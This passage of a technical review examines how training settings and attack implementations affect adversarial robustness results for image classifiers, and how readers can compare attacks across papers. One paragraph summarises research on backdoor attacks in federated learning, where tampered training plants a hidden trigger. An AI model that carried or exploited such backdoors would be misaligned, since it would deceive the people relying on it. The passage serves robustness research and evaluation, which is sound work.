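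These two explanations are hard to reconcile. Anti-aliasing can make a network more shift-invariant, so it should reduce robustness if invariance is the main cause of vulnerability, but the anti-aliased networks were more robust.

### Kernel size

A larger kernel feeds more pixels into each feature, but its effect on adversarial distance depends on the learned weights. If a k×k kernel averages its pixels, its gradient has length 1/k, so larger kernels are harder to influence with an L2 attack. If its weights resemble the usual random starting values, with a variance of about 1/k², the gradient's length stays near 1 for any k and the sum of absolute weights grows in proportion to k. In that case, a larger kernel is no harder to influence with an L2 attack and is easier to influence with an L-infinity attack.

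*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) supports the averaging case. Smoothing the first layer's kernels, so that neighbouring weights became more alike, made networks more robust to the fast gradient sign method and PGD but sharply reduced their accuracy on unaltered images.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, found that kernel size had a large effect on a 20-layer residual network, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. They trained ten copies per setting on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table gives their averages for zero padding, which adds a border of zeros around each feature map. They used a small perturbation budget for normally trained networks and a larger one for adversarially trained ones, so only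 differences within a column are meaningful.

| Kernel size | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 8.52% | 36.88% |
| 5×5 | 17.69% | 37.48% |
| 7×7 | 29.06% | 37.42% |
| 9×9 | 39.18% | 37.49% |

With ordinary training, the largest kernels raised robust accuracy by 31 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.26% to 88.22%. Kernel size hardly mattered with adversarial training, so a correction for kernel size estimated under one kind of training would be wrong for the other.

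Larger kernels also have more weights, which makes their effect hard to isolate. *RobArch* (2023) reports that going from 3×3 to 7×7 kernels made a large network more robust but also raised its parameter count from 25.56 million to 75.86 million. Dilation, which spreads a kernel's weights over a wider area without adding any, lowered accuracy instead. *RobArch* conjectures that a wider view helps the attacker and that the extra capacity of larger kernels outweighs this. The dilation result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

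Other studies conflict on whether larger kernels improve robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested 64 combinations of kernel sizes and found that larger kernels did not generally help, although they began to help when the images were enlarged to 128×128. *First line of defense* (2024) found that 15×15 kernels in one part of the network improved robustness at every attack strength tested. The LeNet result, a modest gain from larger kernels, falls between these and can't be taken as a general rule.

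### Optimiser

Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and the optimiser affects which one training reaches. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSprop divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so weights with small gradients still change substantially. If that estimate used only the current gradient, this would become sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign.

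Suppose a linear model has to predict 10 from the input (3, 1), and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (3, 1) and ends at (3, 1), since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Sign descent moves both weights equally and ends at (2.5, 2.5), which also gives 10. The second solution equals the first plus (−0.5, 1.5), which doesn't change the output on the training input but can be exploited by an attacker. The weight vector has length 3.16 after gradient descent and 3.54 after sign descent, so an L2 attack needs an 11% smaller change to shift the second model's output by the same amount.

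Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, proved that among linear regression models that fit the data perfectly, those with smaller weights are more robust. The worst-case loss of such a model under an L2 budget of ε is ε²‖w‖²/2. This result depends on regression fixing the scale of the output. In classification, larger weights can also increase the margin, so the distance to the decision boundary need not change.

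They then showed that, for a problem with three inputs, sign descent generally ends with larger weights than gradient descent if the weights start near zero and the data vary mostly in one direction. In their simulation, the worst-case loss was 1.146 times as high with sign descent. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) contains a similar proof for another artificial problem, covering both L2 and L-infinity attacks.

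Ma and colleagues also tested real networks on seven image data sets. They tried a wide range of learning rates, trained every network for 200 passes through the data and used no weight decay. This removes two possible confounders in the earlier optimiser comparisons. Robust accuracy in the table is the average accuracy under random noise, L2 attacks and L-infinity attacks, from three training runs. The last column gives an upper bound on how much the network can magnify a change in its input, found by multiplying the bounds for its layers.

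| Data set | Optimiser | Robust accuracy | Bound on magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 77.97% | 3.80 |
| | Adam | 65.64% | 5.75 |
| | RMSprop | 63.54% | 6.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 63.21% | 26.81 |
| | Adam | 57.71% | 28.70 |
| | RMSprop | 56.47% | 37.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 55.65% | 40.41 |
| | Adam | 45.25% | 41.87 |
| | RMSprop | 47.55% | 41.71 |

SGD gave the most robust networks on all seven data sets, leading Adam by 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered images differed little. SGD also had the lowest bound every time, which agrees with the linear theory, but the bound doesn't explain the size of the effect. On CIFAR-100 the three bounds are within 4% of one another, yet robust accuracy differs by up to 10 points. Possible reasons are that the bound is loose and that it leaves out the margin.

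To test where the extra sensitivity lies, Ma and colleagues added noise restricted to either coarse or fine patterns in the image. The coarsest noise affected all the networks about equally, but finer noise harmed those trained with Adam or RMSprop much more than the others. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images had barely reduced accuracy, which shows that fine patterns contribute little to it. Training therefore does little to control how a network responds to these patterns, much as it does little to control the cancelling part (−0.5, 1.5) in the example.

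The optimiser matters with adversarial training too. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 48.51% with SGD with momentum, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately.

Zimmer and Karame, however, cite an earlier study of their own in which the optimiser and architecture had only a minimal impact on robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper describe a large comparison in which AdamW did better for small networks and SGD for larger ones. SGD's advantage is well supported for the networks that Ma and colleagues tested, but the size of the advantage, and perhaps which optimiser does better, depends on the rest of the training.

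### Depth, width and activation function

Each layer of a network can magnify changes to its input. If every layer could magnify a change by a factor of up to 1.5, five layers could magnify it by up to 7.6 and ten layers by up to 58. These are upper limits, and a deeper network can also learn a larger margin, so it isn't necessarily easier to attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, the vulnerability of a wide class of ReLU networks with standard random starting weights grows with the square root of the number of input pixels, almost regardless of architecture. In a single neuron with d inputs, a typical starting weight has size 1/√d, so an L-infinity attack that moves every pixel by ε can shift the output by about d × ε/√d = ε√d. This shift roughly doubles from MNIST to CIFAR-10 images. Differences in vulnerability between trained architectures must therefore come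 mainly from training.

This may be why comparisons of trained networks disagree. Singla and colleagues found AlexNet more robust than residual networks when both had ordinary training. When Xu and colleagues used adversarial training, AlexNet reached only 36.57%, compared with 53.50% for a residual network. They also cite a finding that making the last stage of a wide residual network shallower and narrower improved its robustness. Pang and colleagues compared six architectures under the same adversarial training recipe and found that they differed by less than 4 percentage points, which is less than the gap between SGD and AdamW.

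The activation function changes the gradient. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, while the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and only 0.007 at an input of 5. When a network's sigmoid neurons sit in this flat region, gradient masking makes the simple rule give a large distance even if the boundary is close.

Pang and colleagues compared activation functions under adversarial training. Robust accuracy against PGD was 53.58% for ReLU, 54.30% for softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and 49.12% for tanh. The tanh network used a tenth of the standard weight decay because the full amount made it perform much worse, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function.

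### Is overfitting the common cause?

Burkard and Lagesse proposed that settings which reduce overfitting also increase adversarial distance. A network overfits when it learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. If adversarial examples are a kind of unfamiliar image, a network that generalises better should resist them better. The table compares this idea with the direction of their results. Its second column gives the effect each setting is usually expected to have on overfitting, because they didn't report how much each network overfitted.

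| Change to LeNet | Usual effect on overfitting | Expected distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More input dropout | Less | Longer | Longer |
| A little dropout on the fully connected layer | Less | Longer | Slightly longer |
| Larger pooling windows | Less | Longer | Shorter |
| Larger stride | Less (smaller maps) | Longer | Shorter |
| Smaller kernels | Less (fewer weights per kernel) | Longer | Shorter |
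| Penalty on kernel weights | Less | Longer | No significant change |
| Fewer fully connected layers | Less | Longer | No significant change |

Only the two dropout results fit Burkard and Lagesse's idea. They listed pool size as support, but they had also described pooling as a way to prevent overfitting, and larger pools shortened the distance. They acknowledged that the idea was hard to reconcile with their finding that the number of layers and neurons had no substantial effect.

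The result for weight penalties may have an explanation other than overfitting. In a ReLU network, halving a layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. If a penalty covers only the convolution kernels, training can shrink them and compensate in a later layer without changing the margin or the gradient. Burkard and Lagesse also didn't report how strong their penalties were. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) studied models that classify an image by its similarity to training images, and found that the strength of a weight penalty mattered little until it was very large. At that point it improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

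Other experiments contradict the idea more directly. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept training networks after the training loss had reached its minimum, ordinary test accuracy improved further but robustness fell severely. In Gavrikov and Keuper's kernel experiment, robustness rose while ordinary test accuracy fell.

A narrower version of the idea may still be right. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients differed strikingly in size between training and test images, so a network's low sensitivity on training images may not carry over to new ones. Pang and colleagues found that, in adversarial training, too little weight decay made robust accuracy overfit, and that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. In both cases, the network's resistance to small changes fails to generalise, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure that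 resistance.

Measuring the margin and the gradient separately for each LeNet variant would be a more direct test than any of these. This needs only one forward and one backward pass per image and rival class, far less computation than a full Carlini-Wagner attack. It would show whether larger pools, for instance, shorten the distance by reducing the margin or by increasing the gradient. If the distances estimated from the margin and gradient matched the measured distances poorly, that would suggest curvature.

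## Deciding whether one paper's figure can be adjusted to another's

If researchers knew the effect of each training setting, a reader could try to correct for it. Suppose one paper reports a mean distance of 2.0 for its attack on a network trained with SGD, and another reports 1.8 for a different attack on a network trained with Adam. On LeNet, Burkard and Lagesse measured 2.28 with SGD and 2.16 with Adam, a ratio of 1.06. Multiplying 1.8 by this ratio gives an estimate of 1.9 for the second attack on an SGD-trained network, so it would still look stronger than the first.

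In the notation used earlier, the correction estimates the missing result f(A₂, M₁) as

f(A₂, M₁) ≈ f(A₂, M₂) × f(A, M₁) ÷ f(A, M₂)

where A is an attack that someone has run on both kinds of model. The estimate is good only if the ratio stays the same when the attack, the architecture or the data changes. If the two models differ in several settings, the separate ratios must also combine in a predictable way.

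Even in the Adam example, the ratio is uncertain. Ravikumar and colleagues found that training with Adam shortened the distance by 2% to 35%, depending on the network and data set. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.54, which puts the corrected figure between 1.84 and 2.77. The second attack looks stronger than the first at one end of this range and much weaker at the other.

### Pooling, kernels and dropout on other networks

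For other settings, even the direction of the effect changes. In his 2021 thesis, *Adversarial Example Resistant Hyperparameters and Deep Learning Networks*, which extended the LeNet study, Eric Hulderson tested a version of LeNet, the deeper VGG16 and the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 on five data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and hand signs. He used the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack (EAD), a close relative that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

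For each of the 30 combinations of architecture, data set and attack, Hulderson used 100 models with default settings to measure run-to-run variation, then changed one setting at a time and attacked the resulting model. The table shows the mean distances for different max-pooling windows in five of the combinations. LeNet and VGG16 use 2×2 windows by default.

| Network, data and attack | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | Default models: mean (standard deviation) |
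|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 1.08 | 2.65 | 5.88 | 2.78 | 6.45 | 1.24 (0.72) |
| LeNet, MNIST, EAD | 1.61 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 1.21 (0.68) |
| LeNet, traffic signs, Carlini-Wagner | 1.49 | 0.53 | 0.84 | – | – | 0.56 (0.24) |
| VGG16, MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 2.94 | 8.90 | 10.34 | 33.53 | 10.28 | 10.34 (6.71) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 1.72 | 7.60 | 14.67 | 34.77 | 7.36 | 3.71 (1.73) |

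The first row covers the same type of network, data set and attack as the original LeNet study, but shows the opposite trend. Burkard and Lagesse's distance fell from 2.29 to 1.84 as the pooling window grew from 2×2 to 6×6, while Hulderson's rose from 1.08 to 6.45. To adjust a figure from a network with 6×6 pooling to one with 2×2 pooling, a reader would multiply it by 1.24 using Burkard and Lagesse's results, or by 0.17 using Hulderson's.

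Hulderson's default optimiser was Adam rather than SGD. Hulderson also accepted models whose accuracy was within 10% of the default average, while Burkard and Lagesse required at least 98%. Neither study shows which difference, if any, caused the reversal.

The effect of kernel size also reversed between the two papers. On VGG16, 2×2 kernels gave the longest Carlini-Wagner distance on all four data sets for which Hulderson lists results. On CIFAR-10, for example, the distance was 8.40 with 2×2 kernels and 2.41 with the default 3×3. On Burkard and Lagesse's LeNet, 2×2 kernels gave the shortest distance of any size they tried.

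Input dropout, the only setting that had clearly protected LeNet in the earlier study, made a notable difference in only three of the 30 combinations, two with VGG16 and one with ResNet-50. The most protective rate varied from 10% to 40%. The lack of a notable difference on LeNet doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Hulderson's LeNet models varied too much for an effect of that size to show. The largest gain from input dropout had been 15%, which on a mean of 1.24 would be about 0.19, or a quarter of the standard deviation between default models.

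### How much identical models differed

Several of Hulderson's variants repeat the default LeNet settings under another name, which gives a direct view of this variation. According to the thesis's list of defaults, LeNet uses ReLU, 2×2 pooling, biases that start at zero, a stride of 1 and batches of 128 images. The rows for these values should therefore agree, apart from chance. On MNIST they are:

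| Row that repeats the defaults | Carlini-Wagner distance | EAD distance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 2×2 pooling | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Biases start at zero | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| Batch size of 128 | 1.86 | – |
| Stride of 1 | – | 0.86 |

The Carlini-Wagner distances differ fourfold and the EAD distances more than sevenfold. All lie within about two standard deviations of the default mean, so random variation between training runs could explain the differences. A reader who took the ReLU and batch-size rows as two different models would calculate a correction factor of 4 for a nonexistent change.

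The standard deviation was 58% of the mean here but only 1.3% in Burkard and Lagesse's study. Any correction must use an average over many training runs, unless the run-to-run spread is known to be small. Hulderson trained 100 default models per combination but apparently only one for each changed setting.

The method for rating each setting also makes false positives likely. Hulderson compared the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the distances with those of the default models, expressed each difference in standard deviations and added up the four. A total of 4 counted as a medium effect and 8 as a high one. A model that is one standard deviation above average on all four statistics therefore rates as medium, even though about one in six ordinary training runs would be that far above average on any given one. Each setting had up to eight values, and the highest-scoring one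 determined its rating. A setting that only shortened the distance received no rating.

The largest pooling effects are harder to dismiss, because the 6×6 result on LeNet is about seven standard deviations above the default mean. But the distance drops back at 5×5, and a real effect of window size would probably change more steadily.

### Distances too large to be true

With two other settings in the thesis, the Carlini-Wagner distance on LeNet with MNIST was far larger than the default's 1.24. It was 65.3 when all biases started at one and 167.7 with sigmoid activation. Hulderson concluded that these settings were the most protective.

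If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a distance is impossible. An attacker can change each of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 image by at most 1, which gives a maximum L2 distance of √784 = 28. Hulderson defines the distance as Euclidean but doesn't give the pixel scale, so the numbers have two possible explanations.

- The pixels might run from 0 to 255. The maximum would then be 7,140, but the default distance of 1.24 would equal only 0.005 on the usual scale. That is hundreds of times smaller than other studies have measured on MNIST.
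- The figures might be squared distances on the usual scale. The maximum would be 784, the default distance about 1.1, and the two extreme distances about 8 and 13. All of these are possible.

Squared distances are the more likely explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared distance and a program could easily output that value without taking the root. If so, the correct ratios would be the square roots of those in the thesis, and the gain from 6×6 pooling on LeNet would be a factor of 2.4 instead of 6.

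Taking roots still leaves a sigmoid network that needs about 12 times as much change as the default. The network might be that robust, or the attack might have failed to find much closer adversarial examples. Several results suggest that the attack failed:

- Burkard and Lagesse measured 2.26 for sigmoid and 2.25 for ReLU on the same type of network, with the same attack.
- Replacing any image with uniform mid-grey changes each pixel by at most 0.5, a squared distance of at most 196. EAD's figure for sigmoid on LeNet was 216. An attack that changes a digit more than erasing it would isn't finding small changes.
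- On ResNet-50 with sigmoid activation, both attacks failed outright, even after Hulderson raised their confidence setting step by step to 5. Some of these failures first appeared in the data as distances close to zero.

Hulderson suggested that the sigmoid's small slope may hide the gradient from a white-box attack, which would be a case of gradient masking.

The all-ones bias has a more plausible explanation. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative has a zero gradient and may never recover during training, so starting the biases at one could keep more neurons active. To test this, Hulderson trained five more LeNets with 100 to 2,000 neurons in the hidden layer. The distance grew with the number of neurons when the biases started at one, but stayed flat or fell slightly when they started at zero.

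This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the network is more robust, because Hulderson didn't count the active neurons or try a gradient-free attack. Burkard and Lagesse had rated the effect of initial biases as low.

The problem also occurs in ordinary settings. On default VGG16 networks trained on MNIST, the mean distance was 10.3 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 427 for EAD, so EAD missed much closer adversarial examples. EAD doesn't minimise L2 distance alone, but that can hardly explain a 41-fold gap, since the two attacks gave almost the same result on LeNet (1.24 and 1.21). A reader who used the LeNet results to estimate EAD's VGG16 figure from the Carlini-Wagner one would expect about 10.

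### When the order of two attacks reverses

Zimmer and Karame provide clearer evidence that a training setting can affect two attacks in opposite ways. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate (how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step), weight decay, momentum and batch size. Most of their results are averages of three training runs.

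Each model faced two attacks on 1,000 test images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, built adversarial examples on ten surrogate models of various architectures. The query attack, Square Attack, tried random square-shaped changes and kept those that helped the attack, using up to 500 queries per image. The table shows how the learning rate affected a single ResNet-18.

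| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | Transfer |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | Transfer |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% | Transfer |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | Query |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | Query |

The transfer attack is far stronger at the default learning rate, where it leaves no robust accuracy, but the query attack is stronger at 0.001. Two papers could therefore each run both attacks fairly on one model and reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the model tested. No single correction for the learning rate could reconcile their results, because moving from 0.1 to 0.001 raises robust accuracy under one attack by 31 percentage points and lowers it under the other by 6.

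The drop from 26% to 20% under the query attack could be chance. Zimmer and Karame list the default model in four tables, with robust accuracies of 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% against this attack. The change under the transfer attack is much larger than the spread between those figures, and the default model scored 0% against the transfer attack in all four tables. The reversal therefore depends mainly on the transfer attack, and the 35-point gap at a learning rate of 0.0001 is far too wide to be noise.

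The lower learning rate also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 89%. The reversal also occurred on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy from 11% to 20% against the transfer attack but reduced it from 34% to 12% against the query attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell further there, from 69% to 47%. This loss can't explain the reversal, because both attacks were tested on the same model with the same errors.

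The learning rate at which the order changes isn't fixed either. Zimmer and Karame also tested ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs they averaged. For an ensemble of seven ResNet-18 networks, each trained on all the data, the transfer attack was still stronger at a learning rate of 0.001, leaving robust accuracy at 28%, compared with 35% under the query attack. The order had reversed by 0.0001. A larger query limit would presumably change that learning rate too, since it would help only the query attack.

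### Why the two attacks respond differently

Zimmer and Karame explain the result through smoothness, meaning how little the gradient changes as the image changes. Earlier work found that a smaller learning rate tends to produce a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Zimmer and Karame argue that such a network also has higher curvature with respect to the image. They confirmed on 100 CIFAR-10 images that curvature rose as the learning rate fell.

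Higher curvature can bring the decision boundary closer, as the bound in the previous section showed, which helps a query attack. A transfer attack has a different difficulty, because it follows the gradients of its surrogates. If the surrogate's gradient makes an angle θ with the target's gradient g, a small step of L2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

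A white-box attack can follow g, so its cos θ is 1. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at various rates, and found a median cosine of about 0.25 at the higher rates and near 0 at the lowest. For a gradient of the same length, a step along the surrogate's gradient therefore had about a quarter of the white-box effect at the higher rates and almost none at the lowest.

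Their formal argument is weaker than these measurements. They state that an upper bound on the transfer rate falls as the target becomes less smooth. But higher curvature in the target makes a denominator in the bound smaller, which raises the bound. The bound falls only if the gradients also become different enough to outweigh this. Even then, a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee that fewer examples transfer.

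The surrogates used default training settings, so a target trained at a learning rate of 0.1 resembled them more closely than one trained at 0.001. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might recover some of the lost success, but Zimmer and Karame didn't report this test. The 31-point gain may therefore be specific to this pairing of target and surrogates. To correct a transfer result, a reader would need to know how both were trained.

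### Limits at 0% and settings in combination

Figures at the end of a scale can't be corrected, because multiplying 0% by any ratio still gives 0%. The transfer attack left 0% robust accuracy at every learning rate from 0.02 to 0.4, but 31% at 0.001. Two transfer attacks that both reach 0% on a default model might therefore differ widely on another target without the 0% figures showing any difference.

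Zimmer and Karame's search for good combinations of settings shows that the effects of individual settings can't simply be added together either. The best single ResNet-18 they selected had a learning rate of 0.13, weight decay of about 0.00002, momentum of 0.87 and a batch size of 1,024. Its robust accuracy against the transfer attack was 51%. When they changed one setting at a time, robust accuracy at the tested value nearest to this model's was 0% for the learning rate, 17% for weight decay, 0% for momentum and 12% for batch size.

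Adding these gains to the default's 0% predicts 29%, but the winning model reached 51%. Part of the difference may be luck, because that model was the best of about 100 combinations. It also had a slightly higher learning rate than the default, although a lower one had worked better in the single-setting tests. A reader with only those tests would have expected no gain from the learning rate.

### A study in which optimiser and architecture seemed not to matter

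*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) examines whether an ensemble resists transfer attacks better when its members differ from one another. Zimmer and Karame cite it for the claim that optimiser and architecture have little effect on robustness. That claim appears to make corrections for those settings unnecessary, but the study addressed a different question.

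Andreina and colleagues built ensembles of three, five or seven networks. In some, all members had the same optimiser, architecture and learning-rate schedule. In others, one or more of these varied at random from member to member. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of variety added to robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Variety among members | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
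|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | −0.1 | −1.3 to 1.0 |
| Architectures | +0.8 | −0.4 to 1.9 |
| Learning-rate schedules | −0.9 | −2.0 to 0.3 |

These intervals rule out a large benefit from mixing optimisers or architectures, but they don't show what happens when a single target changes from SGD to Adam. An ensemble that mixes the two could perform about as well as one with a single optimiser even if the two optimisers produced quite different networks, because the differences could average out. Andreina and colleagues tested only transfer attacks, and they tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for each network, in up to 100 trials per tuning round, which may have removed differences that would appear between untuned models.

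Andreina and colleagues repeated each experiment with five base configurations that differed in architecture, optimiser and schedule. For three-member ensembles without added variety, robust accuracy averaged 60%, with a margin of 4 to 5 points. This suggests that the choice of configuration probably had little effect on tuned ensembles under these attacks.

The same regression estimates that separate tuning adds 34.5 points on CIFAR-10, but this figure isn't a usable correction either, because each separately tuned network trained on its own share of the data, while the networks in the comparison ensembles trained on all of it. Zimmer and Karame's later results suggest that splitting the data has a large effect. At the default settings, an ensemble of seven had 0% robust accuracy against the transfer attack when every member trained on all the data, and 63% when each trained on a separate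 share.

On Fashion MNIST, the estimated gain from tuning was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ordinary ensembles already had about 95% robust accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

### Settings that favour the authors' own attack

Corrections also assume that authors choose their training settings independently of the attack. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, describe a case where the choice favoured the attack. They studied federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and backdoor attacks, which tamper with that training so that a hidden trigger later causes an error the attacker chose.

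In the published set-up of A3FL, a backdoor attack on federated learning, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, the backdoor's average success after the attack ended fell by about 42%, and the time it remained effective fell by up to 79%. Accuracy on the main task also fell, by up to 9.7%. Backdoors work differently from adversarial examples, but the same risk arises whenever authors train the model they attack, and a correction based on typical settings would miss the effect of an unusual one.

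### What to do with two papers

A reader who wants to know which of two published attacks is stronger can take the following steps in order, and stop as soon as one gives an answer.

1. Check whether both papers attacked the same trained model, with the same images, goal, access and scoring rule. This can happen when both used publicly released weights. If so, compare the figures directly, provided that both attacks ran properly.
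2. Look for a source that ran both attacks on one model. The later paper may include the earlier attack as a baseline, or a benchmark may cover both. Use that comparison and ignore the gap between the two papers. The ranking applies to that model and may not hold for one trained differently.
3. Find out whether either paper's model is available. If it is, run the other paper's attack on it. This measures f(A₂, M₁) or its counterpart, so there is nothing left to estimate.
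4. Discard any figure that exceeds the largest possible distance, and don't try to adjust a success rate of 0% or 100%.
5. List every difference between the two target models. For each one, look for a measured effect on the same architecture and data, with the same kind of training and a similar attack. If a paper omits a setting, or if nobody has measured its effect under similar conditions, leave the attacks unranked.
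6. If measurements exist for every difference, apply the lowest and highest plausible effects rather than a single average, and allow for variation between training runs. Rank the attacks only if the order stays the same across the whole range, and treat the ranking as tentative. In the example of 2.0 and 1.8, the corrected second figure ran from 1.84 to 2.77, so the two papers don't show which attack is stronger.

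## Checking the attack's own settings and code

Two papers can run the same named attack on the same trained model and still report different figures because they used different settings or code for the attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues found that one attack scored 91% on their scale with its authors' code and 26% with a public library's version. A reader who compares two attacks therefore has to check how well the authors ran each one and on which model.

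### What each setting changes

Most attacks use an optimiser to adjust the image while the network's weights stay fixed. This optimiser is separate from the one that trained the network. Either can be Adam or gradient descent, so "we used Adam" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which one. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, uses Adam to find its change to the image, whichever optimiser trained the network.

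In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by combining four losses, four optimisers, three distance measures, three ways of deciding which pixels to favour, and two on-off choices. Only eight of the attacks already existed. No attack was the best at every budget. On MNIST, the best L2 combination needed half as much change to the image as the Carlini-Wagner attack to push accuracy below 1%.

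**Loss.** The loss is the quantity the attack tries to raise or lower. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the probability the network gives to the right class. The logit difference is the right class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is right. The logit difference is 8 − 5 = 3, and the ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.5. If a second network's scores are always ten times as large, its adversarial distances are the same and its ratio is still 0.5, but its logit difference is 30. Cross-entropy is the loss most affected by this scaling, because its gradient shrinks with the total probability of the wrong classes. That probability is about 5% in the first network and about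 10⁻¹³ in the second, where rounding errors can distort the gradient. An attack based on cross-entropy may therefore fail on the second network, although the two are equally easy to fool.

**Optimiser.** Plain gradient descent follows the current gradient. Momentum carries over part of the previous step, which can take the attack past a point where gradient descent would stall. Adam sets a separate step size for each pixel and often finds adversarial examples sooner.

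**Step size and number of steps.** With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, five steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by only 5/255, so the attack can't reach adversarial examples further out. Steps that are too large overshoot the decision boundary. If the boundary is 0.32 away, an attack with steps of 0.1 first succeeds at 0.4 and overstates the distance by 25%. Many attacks avoid this by shrinking their steps as they go.

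A restart runs the attack again from a new random point near the image and keeps the best result. If one run has a 20% chance of fooling the model on some image, five independent runs have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance. Repeated sampling similarly raises success rates on language models. But if the total number of steps is fixed, each of the five runs gets only a fifth of them. Random starts can also weaken an attack. Sheatsley and colleagues found that under L0, which counts the pixels changed, a random start used up most of the budget at once because it alters so many pixels.

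**Query limit.** For a white-box attack, a query is either a forward pass, which computes the network's output, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. With a limit of 2,000 queries, an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step can run for 1,000 steps, but an attack that uses one forward and two backward passes per step can run for only 666.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

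Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under that limit of 2,000 queries per image. They took the code from six public libraries and from the attack authors' own repositories. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 also ran on four ImageNet models. That makes 650 pairs of implementation and model, although the paper's total is 815. Two of the nine models had no defence. They included another that was known to mask its gradients, to see how the attacks would perform against it.

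Every attack aimed to cause any wrong answer. A software wrapper around each model counted the queries, stopped the attack at the query limit and kept the smallest successful change found. Many implementations return only the last image they reach, which may be worse than an earlier one. Cinà and colleagues used the attacks' default settings, except that they cut the number of steps in most Carlini-Wagner implementations to fit the limit.

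Attacks with a fixed budget needed an extra search to produce a distance. For L-infinity, the search started with a budget of 1/255 and doubled it until the attack succeeded, or halved it until the attack failed. It then repeatedly tried the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked. Ten runs shared the 2,000 queries, which left about 100 steps for each.

The benchmark scores each attack by its *optimality*, which compares it with the best result that any tested attack found on each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the best results fool the model on every image. S is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy between budgets of 0 and ε₀, and S* is the same area for the best results. Then

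optimality = (ρε₀ − S) ÷ (ρε₀ − S*)

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

For attacks A and B from the first section, ε₀ is 0.9, and ρ is 1 if the model classifies all five images correctly before the attack. The area under each curve is then the mean distance, with every distance above 0.9 counted as 0.9.

| | Distances on the five images | Area up to 0.9 | Optimality |
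|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.72 | (0.9 − 0.72) ÷ 0.2 = 90% |
| Attack B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | (0.9 − 0.80) ÷ 0.2 = 50% |
| Best of both | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 100% |

Attack A scores far higher than B, although its mean distance is larger (1.0 against 0.8). Optimality does not measure how far beyond 0.9 attack A had to go on the last two images.

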